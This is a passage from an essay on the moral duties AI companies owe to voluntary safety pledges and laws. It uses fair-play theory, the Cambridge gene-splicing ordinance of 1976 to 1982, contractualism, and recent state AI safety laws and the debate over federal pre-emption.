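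Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, replies for the defenders of fair play that Nozick's neighbour has received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, people must have tried to get it or have taken it willingly and knowingly, which includes understanding that it comes from other people's cooperation and thinking it is worth their share of the burden. In one of Simmons's examples, a man refuses to help his neighbours dig a well, then draws water from it at night. He has accepted the benefit, so he owes a share of the work despite his refusal. Simmons calls benefits that reach people whatever they do "open" benefits. He doubts that most people accept these in his sense, which is partly why he thinks fair play binds so few citizens.

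Greater public trust in AI is an open benefit. The Paris signatories also plan to produce material that a company would have to seek out. If they circulate a warning about a new way of stealing models, Google could ask for a copy. If they publish their test results in a directory, Google's engineers could consult them before designing their own tests. A company that regularly used this material while keeping its own incidents and results to itself would be much like the man at the well. The comparison fits the warnings better than the directory, because people who publish something for anyone to read have given it away.

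Under Simmons's condition, a firm owes its share only if it thinks the benefit is worth the burden. The result is awkward, because a firm that sincerely doesn't care about safety owes nothing, while a more conscientious competitor that gains exactly as much has to do its share.

### Goods that anyone would want

George Klosko avoids this result by dropping the requirement of acceptance for the most important goods. In *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992), he agrees with Nozick about the public-address system, since people can live well without it. He treats goods that nobody can live well without, such as defence against attack, differently and calls them presumptive goods. He thinks that people who receive such a good have an obligation to contribute, even if they never asked for it, provided that the good is worth what they must contribute, anyone can be presumed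 to want it, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

In the invented industry, full compliance gives each firm a benefit of 24 for a cost of 10, so the scheme is worth its cost. Whether the good is presumptive depends on what that benefit consists of. Extra sales are closer to records and amusing stories. Protection from an epidemic that someone started with a model's help is a presumptive good if anything is. However, a company can't fall ill, so this protection goes to its staff and owners, along with everyone else in the world.

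Critics of Klosko suspect that the obligation really comes from the importance of the good. If so, a natural duty would explain his cases without appealing to fairness. The example of the six firms gives this objection some support. If the sixth firm gained nothing from the others' compliance but had a model that could help someone make a pathogen, it would surely still have to test the model. If it instead made only a chess program and benefited from the trust its competitors had earned, few people would think it had to run pathogen tests to repay them. In both cases the duty to test seems to depend on the danger, not on what the firm gains from the others' compliance.

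Klosko argued in 1994 that a natural duty to support just institutions holds only when its demands are moderate, so it can't explain sacrifices as heavy as military service. He argued that fairness can explain them, because someone who shares fully in a vital benefit may have to bear the same burdens as everyone else who receives it. This is relevant to AI because delaying a major release can be a heavy burden on a developer. The argument is less convincing where the developer's own product is the danger, because a duty not to endanger others doesn't lapse as soon as it becomes demanding.

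Fairness also explains why the other firms have their own grievance. If the sixth firm releases a reckless model, the public can complain about the danger, and the five can also complain that they paid for precautions while it did not. If Google tested its models as carefully as any company that signed in Paris but kept the results out of the common directory, it might endanger nobody. Its wrong, if any, would be failing to do its part of a joint job.

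Still, fair play is most useful for explaining duties when one more contribution hardly matters, as with a single person's taxes. AI safety is mostly different, because a dangerous model from the sixth firm can do harm however careful the other five are. The sixth firm's duty not to release that model is easy to explain without mentioning the others' sacrifices.

### What the signatories have given up

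Outsiders owe the signatories nothing in return if signing required no sacrifice. The companies had already taken or promised some of the Accord's measures, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Eastland names Anthropic and OpenAI among several firms that had previously committed to independent evaluators. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, judge that the Accord goes little beyond existing commitments. AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage* makes the stronger claim that every signatory already operated all four layers. That may be an exaggeration, because in *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) Zuckerberg describes the boards' review of auditors' reports as something the companies are going to do. His wording suggests that the review was new for at least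 some of them.

Restraint that began before the pledge still counts. A company that has paid for outside evaluations for years gives its competitors the same benefit as one that starts tomorrow, and it would be perverse to give the early starter a weaker claim. But the measure has to cost the company something. If an audit attracts enough customers to pay for itself, a sensible company will buy one anyway. In the invented industry, the cost of 10 would then become a profit, so no firm would want to stay out and there would be no free riders.

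The Accord is also probably not a joint enterprise of the kind Hart described. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and most of what follows lists things for each company to do on its own. The regular meetings are the shared part, and Hiscott and Hendrycks ask whether the companies would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The Paris Call comes closer to Hart's description. Its signatories hold that neither states nor companies can manage the risks alone, and they plan a common evaluation framework, which they have not yet built.

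Hart argues that only people who have kept the rules themselves have the right to demand restraint from others. Under the Accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders cannot check whether the signatories are keeping their promises. The News International reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead. The signatories could then show that they had kept their promises, which would put them in a much better position to criticise companies that stayed out.

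Klosko's first two conditions are easier to meet, at least partly. An auditor and a board committee cost little for a company the size of Microsoft or Amazon, and the pledges would be worth the expense if they prevented even a few accidents. It is less clear whether the pledges supply a presumptive good. The Accord's signatories promise controls against biological and chemical threats, but they also say that the four layers will give customers confidence in their products, which is an ordinary commercial benefit.

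### Large companies and small ones

Klosko's condition about fair burdens bears on the common complaint that large companies use safety rules against small competitors. AI Central makes this complaint about the Accord, citing the signatories' statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If legislators did so, the six companies would have written the rules and met them in advance. Mid-sized competitors, independent researchers and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have to build the means to comply from scratch.

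The Accord itself does no such harm, because nobody has to follow it. The worry about later laws is reasonable, since some compliance costs are as high for small companies as for large ones. A start-up of 20 people needs an auditor and a board committee just as Google does. Suppose the sixth firm is a start-up and the rule costs it 22. If all six comply, it nets 2 and the others net 14. The scheme is still barely worth the cost to the start-up, but the burdens are hardly fair, and on Klosko's account it has no obligation to comply on those terms.

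That doesn't mean the start-up has to be exempt. Its compliance is worth 4 to each of the other firms, so they could each pay 2 towards its costs and still gain. Each of the six firms would then net 12, more than the 10 each large firm gets if the start-up stays out. Shared evaluators or publicly funded testing would have a similar effect. Exempting a small developer makes sense only if its models can't do much damage.

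The motives of large companies matter less than critics suggest. A company may support an audit rule because it will hurt a competitor, and the audits may still prevent accidents. But such a motive is a reason to look closely at who wrote the rule and who pays for it.

This complaint is of little use to the best-known absentees. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the Accord, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, and all four are among the largest companies in the world. Several companies that signed in Paris are tiny by comparison, and two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, are known for their work on open models. If Sakana AI can take on these commitments, Google can hardly say that they are too burdensome. Google might have a better reason for holding back, such as not wanting to endorse an evaluation framework that nobody has written yet.

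### What signatories may ask of outsiders

Google and Meta currently have at most a slight duty to follow the Paris Call because it is the rule, and Microsoft and Amazon have an even weaker duty to follow the Accord. These duties would become stronger if the signatories built their common framework, made real sacrifices to follow it, and let others check that they had done so. A company that used the signatories' warnings before then would already owe them something in return, most obviously warnings of its own.

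Even then, it is hard to see who could force an outsider to comply. The signatories set no penalty for themselves, and it would be strange to treat a company that never signed more harshly than one that signed and broke its pledge. Nozick rejected the inference that people who have benefited may be forced to contribute. The signatories may criticise outsiders publicly and decline to work with them. They may also share warnings only with companies that send warnings in return, so that outsiders would have to accept known terms to get what they now get for nothing. But if a warning concerns a serious danger, withholding it from Google would put Google's users at risk, and they have done nothing unfair. So the signatories would have to share their most valuable warnings whatever Google did.

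### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic faced the question of what a company owes when it holds back and its competitors do not. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

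Judged only by the principle of fair play, Anthropic seems to have done nothing wrong. A company that pauses by itself is like the single complier in the invented industry, which gives up 10 for a benefit of 4. It belongs to no scheme whose other members could demand that it hold back. In *The Principle of Fairness and Free-Rider Problems* (1982), the philosopher Richard Arneson distinguished the free rider from two other people who don't contribute. The nervous cooperator wants to do her share but fears that too few others will do theirs. The reluctant cooperator will contribute only if the others do. Neither is trying to live off other people's efforts, and Anthropic could say the same of itself.

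But having a lead is different from having competitors who also show restraint. Under a reciprocal pledge, a company would pause if the others did, and it could do so without a lead because a joint pause leaves everyone roughly where they were. A company that pauses only when it is far ahead does so only when it has little to lose. If all of Anthropic's competitors offered to stop together and Anthropic refused because its lead was too small, it would be behaving like the sixth firm. There is some reason to think it would accept, since AI Central notes that Amodei was publicly calling for slower development by September.

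The old pledge may also have bound Anthropic simply because it was a promise. People may have joined the company or bought its products partly because of it. But the pledge was part of a company policy that had already gone through several versions, and anyone who relied on it could have expected the policy to change again.

If six firms each make their restraint conditional on the others' restraint, all of them may fail to comply, even though each is willing, because none can see what the rest are doing. They need a shared rule and a way to check compliance, and one company's good behaviour provides neither. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that his company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. A competitor that used the delay to catch up would have gained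 from OpenAI's restraint without owing OpenAI anything, because OpenAI was following its own judgement rather than a shared rule.

People outside the industry can make a different complaint against a company that carries on because its competitors do, one that doesn't depend on who signed a pledge or benefited from it. Someone whom a dangerous model might harm took no part in the race, and other companies' recklessness doesn't reduce the risk that this company creates for her. Anthropic could reply that pausing would give the lead to a less careful company and leave her in greater danger. This may be true, but every developer can say the same about the others, and none of them is an impartial judge.

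## Private gene-splicing laboratories and the city of Cambridge, 1976 to 1982

People who live near a dangerous activity can object to it whether or not anyone has signed a pledge. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to biology laboratories. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene-splicing. Nobody was sure whether an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. Federal rules covered only some laboratories, so the city wrote rules for all of them. Those rules later applied to companies that did not exist when the city council voted.

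### Federal rules for federal money

Biologists themselves had warned about the risks of gene splicing. In 1974 many of them endorsed a voluntary halt to some of the more worrying experiments, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how the work could safely continue. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, drew on those discussions in the guidelines it issued in June 1976.

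The guidelines required more protection for experiments that seemed more hazardous. Physical containment had four levels, from P1 to P4, and a P3 laboratory had air locks, limited access and ventilated safety cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to spread to people, such as specially weakened bacteria graded EK2.

A university that ignored the guidelines risked losing its NIH grants. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history of biotechnology around Boston, explains that companies had no such grants to lose, so the guidelines did not bind them. Congress could have closed this gap, but Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a national commission like those that regulated atomic energy died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

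### Nine residents and an ordinance

The dispute in Cambridge began with Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. In February 1976 the university ran a classified ad in a local paper for a public meeting about the construction, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, called public hearings.

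The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that required P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion* from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists critical of the research. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work, but Time's *Doomsday* also describes the narrower moratorium and reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to pause at the council's request. The universities therefore consented to the moratorium, at least formally, but the permanent rules that followed did not require their consent.

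The council also asked for a review board. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he chose its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists because he thought the dispute was among scientists themselves, and few people who knew the subject had an open mind about it. The city's health commissioner chaired the board. The other members included a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse and a nun from a Catholic hospital. Scheffler also lists Sheldon Krimsky as a member. He was a sociologist aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan did not exclude partisans entirely.

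The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. Its members agreed that the research should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The council adopted these in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977):

- Each institution had to write a safety manual, submit it to the city and train all its laboratory staff.
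- The institution's own safety committee had to include a technician and an outside member whom the city approved.
- P3 experiments had to use organisms of at least the EK2 grade, and the city banned anything that the NIH considered too hazardous for that combination.
- Institutions had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether any survived in their workers' intestines.
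- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories.

The ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

The measure passed 9–0 on 7 February 1977, but the councillors were less united than the vote suggests. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban and lost. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci then voted with the others and filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

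Time magazine described the city's rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, wrote to the university's provost that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed.

### Biogen's choice of Cambridge

Scientists from Europe and the United States founded Biogen in 1978, and the company at first tried to avoid rules like these. It put its headquarters in Switzerland and spread its laboratories across several countries so that no single government could delay its work. One founder, the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, feared delays in Cambridge and did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare.

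In 1980 Biogen nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Its scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its managers saw that nearby towns without rules might adopt some at any time. McKibben (1980) reports in *The Gene-Splicers Return* that the company's lawyer, Kenneth Novack, praised the city's predictability and said Biogen already followed the regulations. Company officials also hinted that Biogen would take about 100 jobs elsewhere if the council made trouble.

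Biogen's first letter to the city revealed that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules while revising its code in 1978. The company worked with the city on a replacement, though it could have kept quiet and taken advantage of the gap. It agreed to inspections, fees and health checks for workers, and to sterilise its waste before it reached the sewers. It objected only to a full annual review of its permit, which could have closed a laboratory that had cost millions of dollars to build. The city settled for an annual inspection. In April 1981 the council passed the new ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci against. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the ordinance allowed large-scale commercial work that followed the NIH guidelines and required firms to help pay for the staff who enforced it.

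Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no gene-splicing rules. One of its founders, Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to a meeting and were not reassured, and the company gave up on the site. It opened in Boston after another dispute, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's ordinance, then the most restrictive of its kind in the country, ended up anchoring the industry in the city. In California, by contrast, Cetus stayed in Emeryville after the town passed rules, hoping that nobody would enforce them. Biogen probably cooperated in large part because it needed a site near two universities and feared something worse.

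The NIH began to relax the federal guidelines soon after September 1977, made a major revision in December 1978, and then revised them every few months. Experiments on the risks had found little to worry about, and biologists came to think that bacteria exchange genes in nature far more often than anyone had assumed. Cambridge's ordinance followed the NIH's amendments automatically, but when the NIH moved an experiment to a lower level of containment, the city's committee had to approve the change before a laboratory in Cambridge could use it.

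By 1982 Biogen wanted to grow bacteria in 100 times the volume the city's rules allowed, and no residents came to the hearings to object. That June a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the drains. Nobody seems to have been harmed. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has resulted from gene splicing anywhere since, and that 130 companies now hold permits in the city. The board had to decide in 1976, before most of this evidence existed, so the later record does not show that its decision was wrong.

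### What fair-minded people would have accepted

Biogen knew about Cambridge's rules when it came to the city, so tacit consent could explain much of what it owed the city. That argument doesn't work for David Baltimore, whose laboratory was already there when the city adopted the rules. If he had a moral reason to accept them, that reason may be that he would have agreed to them under fair conditions.

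Rawls described such conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In his "original position", people choose the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about the world, but not their own class, talents or view of the good life, so they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves. Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions, but the idea can also be applied to laboratory safety. Someone choosing a rule for gene-splicing from behind the veil would not know whether they would turn out to be Baltimore, a patient waiting for a new drug, a technician, or a tenant in East Cambridge, where many buildings near Biogen's site had wooden sewer pipes that were over a century old and leaked into basements. They would be very unlikely to let every laboratory set its own precautions, or to ban the research.

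Sullivan wanted something similar when he kept researchers with a stake in the outcome off his board. But disinterested board members differ from people behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be anyone. In its report, the board took pride in having given no weight to the worry that universities would lose funds or researchers. People behind the veil would give that worry some weight, because any of them might be one of the researchers. They would also consider patients in other cities, who were not represented in Cambridge.

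In T. M. Scanlon's test, set out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people know who they are. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Each person objects on her own behalf, and we compare the objections one at a time instead of adding them up. It is unreasonable for her to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more than that principle burdens her.

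The tenant with the leaking pipes can reasonably reject a principle that lets each laboratory decide how much protection an experiment needs, because it exposes her to a danger she did not choose and cannot check, and because sterilising the waste costs the laboratory fairly little. Vellucci's ban is also hard to justify, because scientists would have to abandon their work or leave, and a patient might wait years longer for a treatment, when containment could deal with most of the danger.

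The board's rules avoid both objections, but Baltimore still has one. Melvin Chalfen, the health commissioner at the time of the ordinance, answered scientists like him that a shortage of safe organisms gave them a motive to create some. That is reasonable if the wait is a year, but much less so if the organism never arrives. A technician may also object to having her employer examine her intestinal bacteria, although she is the person most likely to be infected. Scanlon's test rules out the extremes but leaves a fairly wide choice between them. Rules that did not require this examination, or that specified a different grade of bacteria, might have passed equally well, as might several others.

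In January 1977, the Harvard Crimson asked two Harvard professors, Matthew Meselson and George Wald, about the board. They disagreed about the research, but both praised how the board had done its work. This is some evidence that people on both sides could tolerate the result, although respecting the board's work isn't the same as accepting its conclusions. Even if both men had accepted them, that could not have bound anyone else.

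### A contract nobody made

Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his example, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday. Similarly, Baltimore could admit that he would have accepted the city's rules from behind a veil of ignorance and still truthfully say that he never accepted them.

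The usual reply is that hypothetical agreement is a test of reasons rather than a record of a promise. Dworkin himself thought Rawls's argument could survive if the imagined contract was a way of working out what treating people as equals requires. The man's ignorance about his painting is no reason to sell it cheaply. The veil of ignorance is different because it hides only facts that shouldn't count. The tenant has no reason to accept a rule because it would suit Baltimore's career, and asking what Baltimore would choose without knowing about his career sets that fact aside.

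This reply seems right, but it concedes Simmons's point that the merits of the arrangement are what justify it, so mentioning agreement may seem unnecessary. The best reason to mention it is that we then have to justify the rule to each person separately, including whoever comes off worst. If we only calculated total benefit, the value of new medicines might outweigh the danger to a few tenants without anyone asking whether the tenants could reasonably be expected to accept that danger.

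The law did not require the city to justify itself so fully. In the mid-1980s a consulting firm in Cambridge challenged another of the city's health rules, which covered toxic chemicals that the firm was studying for the US Department of Defense. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the rule and decided that health authorities do not have to give reasons for a regulation. So a company could be legally bound by a rule without being told the reasons that would morally justify imposing it on the company.

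Hypothetical agreement is most useful for showing what a laboratory should do when no rule exists, and Cambridge's accidental repeal is an unusually clear example. From 1978 until the new ordinance, no city rule required private laboratories to contain their organisms, although McKibben's article still described the old ordinance as current law in October 1980. The tenant had the same reasons to object to untreated waste as in 1977, so Biogen would have wronged her by releasing it. But she would have had no complaint if the company had failed to send the city a safety manual, since nobody at the city was responsible for reading it.

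### Living side by side

That leaves the question of why anyone should follow the city's particular rules when others would have been just as reasonable. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argues that people who "cannot avoid living side by side" have a duty to leave the state of nature, in which each person relies on his own judgement about rights, and to enter a common legal order. This duty applies even to well-meaning people, because they also disagree about what they owe one another, and if each acts on his own view, the others are at his mercy even when he is right.

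Ptashne's offer to swallow the laboratory's products illustrates this. He was presumably sincere, and later experience suggests he was broadly right about the danger. But the people of Somerville could not test his confidence, and they would have had to live with the consequences if he was wrong. In Kant's view, they could object that he proposed to settle a question about their safety by himself. The residents could not fairly settle it by themselves either, by picketing the building until the company left. Anna Stilz, a present-day follower of Kant, argues that a law can replace these one-sided decisions with one made in everyone's name, provided it gives people equal rights and a say in how it is made.

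Rawls thought that people in the original position would accept a natural duty of justice with two parts. We must support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us". We must also help establish just arrangements where there are none, at least when this isn't too great a burden. The second part fits Biogen's position in 1980 rather well, because there was no valid ordinance to comply with and the company could help the city write one without much burden. It did so for commercial reasons, but that doesn't matter much here, because the duty is to help set up fair rules, whatever the motive.

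### Why this city?

Simmons finds the phrase "apply to us" suspicious. He imagines an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers that treats all philosophers fairly and decides that each of them must pay it dues. However just the institute is, someone who never joined surely owes it nothing, even if it declares that its rules apply to him. A city council also declares that its rules apply to everyone within the city limits, and Simmons asks why that declaration should carry more moral weight than the institute's.

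Jeremy Waldron replied in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993) that some institutions have a limited range because their task is to do justice among a particular set of people. A person is an insider if the institution can't do that task without dealing with her conduct and her claims. Insiders must comply with the institution's rules, while outsiders must only avoid undermining it. Waldron uses Kant to explain why the range is usually a territory. People most urgently need shared rules with those who live nearest, with whom they are most likely to come into conflict.

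On this account, Biogen was an insider in Cambridge because its waste would run into the same sewers as its neighbours' waste, and nobody could protect the neighbours without including Biogen in the rules. The city's declaration did not create that connection. The institute has no comparable claim on the philosopher who never joined, since it can advance its members' careers without him and his absence does them no harm. Biogen's laboratory in Geneva was an outsider to Cambridge, so its only duty regarding the city's rules was not to interfere with them.

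Waldron's answer works best when one institution clearly has the job of making the rules. In Cambridge, several could plausibly claim that job. The NIH had more expertise than the city and had already balanced the risks for the whole country. Congress might have overruled both. Baltimore could say that he supported a just institution, the NIH, and ask why he must also obey a stricter one that knew less biology. The natural duty to support justice doesn't seem to determine which institution he should support.

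In practice he could satisfy both by following the stricter rule, but that does not answer the question. A better answer is that the two bodies had different jobs. The NIH decided which experiments it would fund, and its guidelines did not apply to the company across the street. Only the city had rules for every laboratory that might affect the residents. Even if the scientists had then set up their own review board, better informed than the city's and just as fair, they could not have exempted themselves from the city's rules by obeying that board instead. If each laboratory could choose its own regulator, the neighbours would again have to rely on each laboratory's judgement, which is the problem the common rules were meant to solve. For this reason, Waldron gives weight to whichever institution is actually established and effective in the area.

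This reasoning supports a moral duty to follow the city's rules because they are the rules, including requirements that laboratories would otherwise have no duty to meet, such as the manual. It also supports the city's power to fine a laboratory or close it. The duty covers only rules that people could reasonably accept, so it would not have covered one such as exempting Harvard and closing its competitors.

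The argument is weaker on where the rules should apply. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who supported the ordinance, said that if scientists could not do the research in their laboratories, they would do it in their basements in Belmont, a town just outside Cambridge. Vellucci pointed out that the city's sewers overflowed into the Charles River, which also runs past Boston. People in Belmont and Boston were about as exposed as many Cambridge residents but had no vote in Cambridge. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, went further while trying to calm the debate, saying that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". If he was right, a common rule was needed for many more people than those living in Cambridge.

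### From a laboratory to a model

AI developers are in Branton's situation far more often than Biogen was. The people a laboratory might harm are mostly few and local. In Somerville they could fill a hall, and they had a specific reason to fear a particular drain. A model a company releases online can reach people everywhere on the same day, and those it might harm may never have heard of the company. A Cambridge ordinance on AI would bind a developer with an office in the city but do little for residents if the dangerous model came from California.

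Moving a laboratory also affects local risk differently from moving an AI developer. If Biogen had built its laboratory an hour's drive from Cambridge, people in East Cambridge would have been safer and people near the new site less safe. If an AI developer moves to another state, its old neighbours face about the same risk as before. A health commissioner could also close a laboratory, but no official can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

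Cambridge's way of changing its rules is worth copying, with some caution. The board imposed precautions before anyone had proved a danger, and the city tied them to guidelines that the NIH could loosen as evidence came in. This worked partly because the organisms under study changed little, so results about a weakened strain of bacteria in 1977 were still informative in 1981. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a reassuring test of one may be weak evidence that the next is safe. Rules that relax automatically after a run of safe releases would be riskier for AI than they were for gene-splicing.

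The test of reasonable rejection doesn't depend on distance. A stranger in another country can object to reckless testing for the same reasons as the tenant with the leaking pipes, even if no institution connects her to the developer. Kant's argument also extends beyond a single town. He thought that states and foreigners also need some lawful relation to one another, because the earth's surface is limited and people cannot scatter across it forever. This shows that a common rule for AI is needed, but not that any existing city, state or union may set one for the whole world.

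Where there is no such body, the second part of Rawls's duty still applies, and developers should help establish fair rules if the burden on them is moderate. They can still argue about the terms, as Biogen did over its annual permit, but working to prevent any binding rules is much harder to reconcile with that duty.

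## State safety laws and the companies that opposed them

Biogen argued with Cambridge over the terms of its permit but accepted that there would be an ordinance. Parts of the AI industry spent 2024 and 2025 trying to stop or weaken state safety laws, but California, New York and Illinois passed them anyway. A company that fought such a law never promised to follow it and may think the danger is tiny. If it still has a duty to obey, that may be because the legislature had the right to settle the question, regardless of who was correct about the danger.

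### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach of "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Gluck (2025) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*. A developer of that size must:

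- publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a report on each new model when it releases the model
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- send the state regular summaries of the risks it finds in its own internal use of its models

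A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

The vetoed bill would have required more than SB 53 does, including a yearly independent audit and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $100 million on computing could have been fined up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

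New York similarly scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

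Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that it builds on the other two laws and adds an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three states' laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

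### Supporters and opponents

The companies have not taken consistent positions. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed, but OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's law when Hochul signed it. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that campaigned against the law's sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores.

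In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from regulating further. OpenAI called this plan "reverse federalism", a term the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses. By then OpenAI seems to have objected less to the laws' requirements than to letting fifty state legislatures add to them.

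Musk's company xAI has gone to court over two other state laws. One is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The other was a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems.

### Congress and the courts after the midterms

Congress can override state law by statute, known as pre-emption, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) recounts. President Trump then tried to act without Congress through a December 2025 executive order, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence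 and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

In the November elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that they will lack the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, had predicted a deadlock whatever the result, since Democrats would refuse to displace state laws broadly and Trump was unlikely to sign a bill that left them in place.

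The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that it would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. Trahan now wants the bill to set a "floor" instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year limit on state laws in the federal proposal because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

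xAI's suit over AB 2013 could matter for safety laws as well. The company argues that California violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling in its favour could threaten SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, since all of them depend on disclosure. A lower court refused to suspend AB 2013. On 18 November the federal appeals court heard the case, and its judges sounded sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The Colorado suit never produced a ruling on the original law, because in May the state replaced it with a weaker one.

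Developers covered by SB 53 are legally required to follow it, and those covered by New York's law will be required to follow that law from January. Neither an executive order nor a bill that has not passed changes these obligations.

### Why a fair vote might bind the losers

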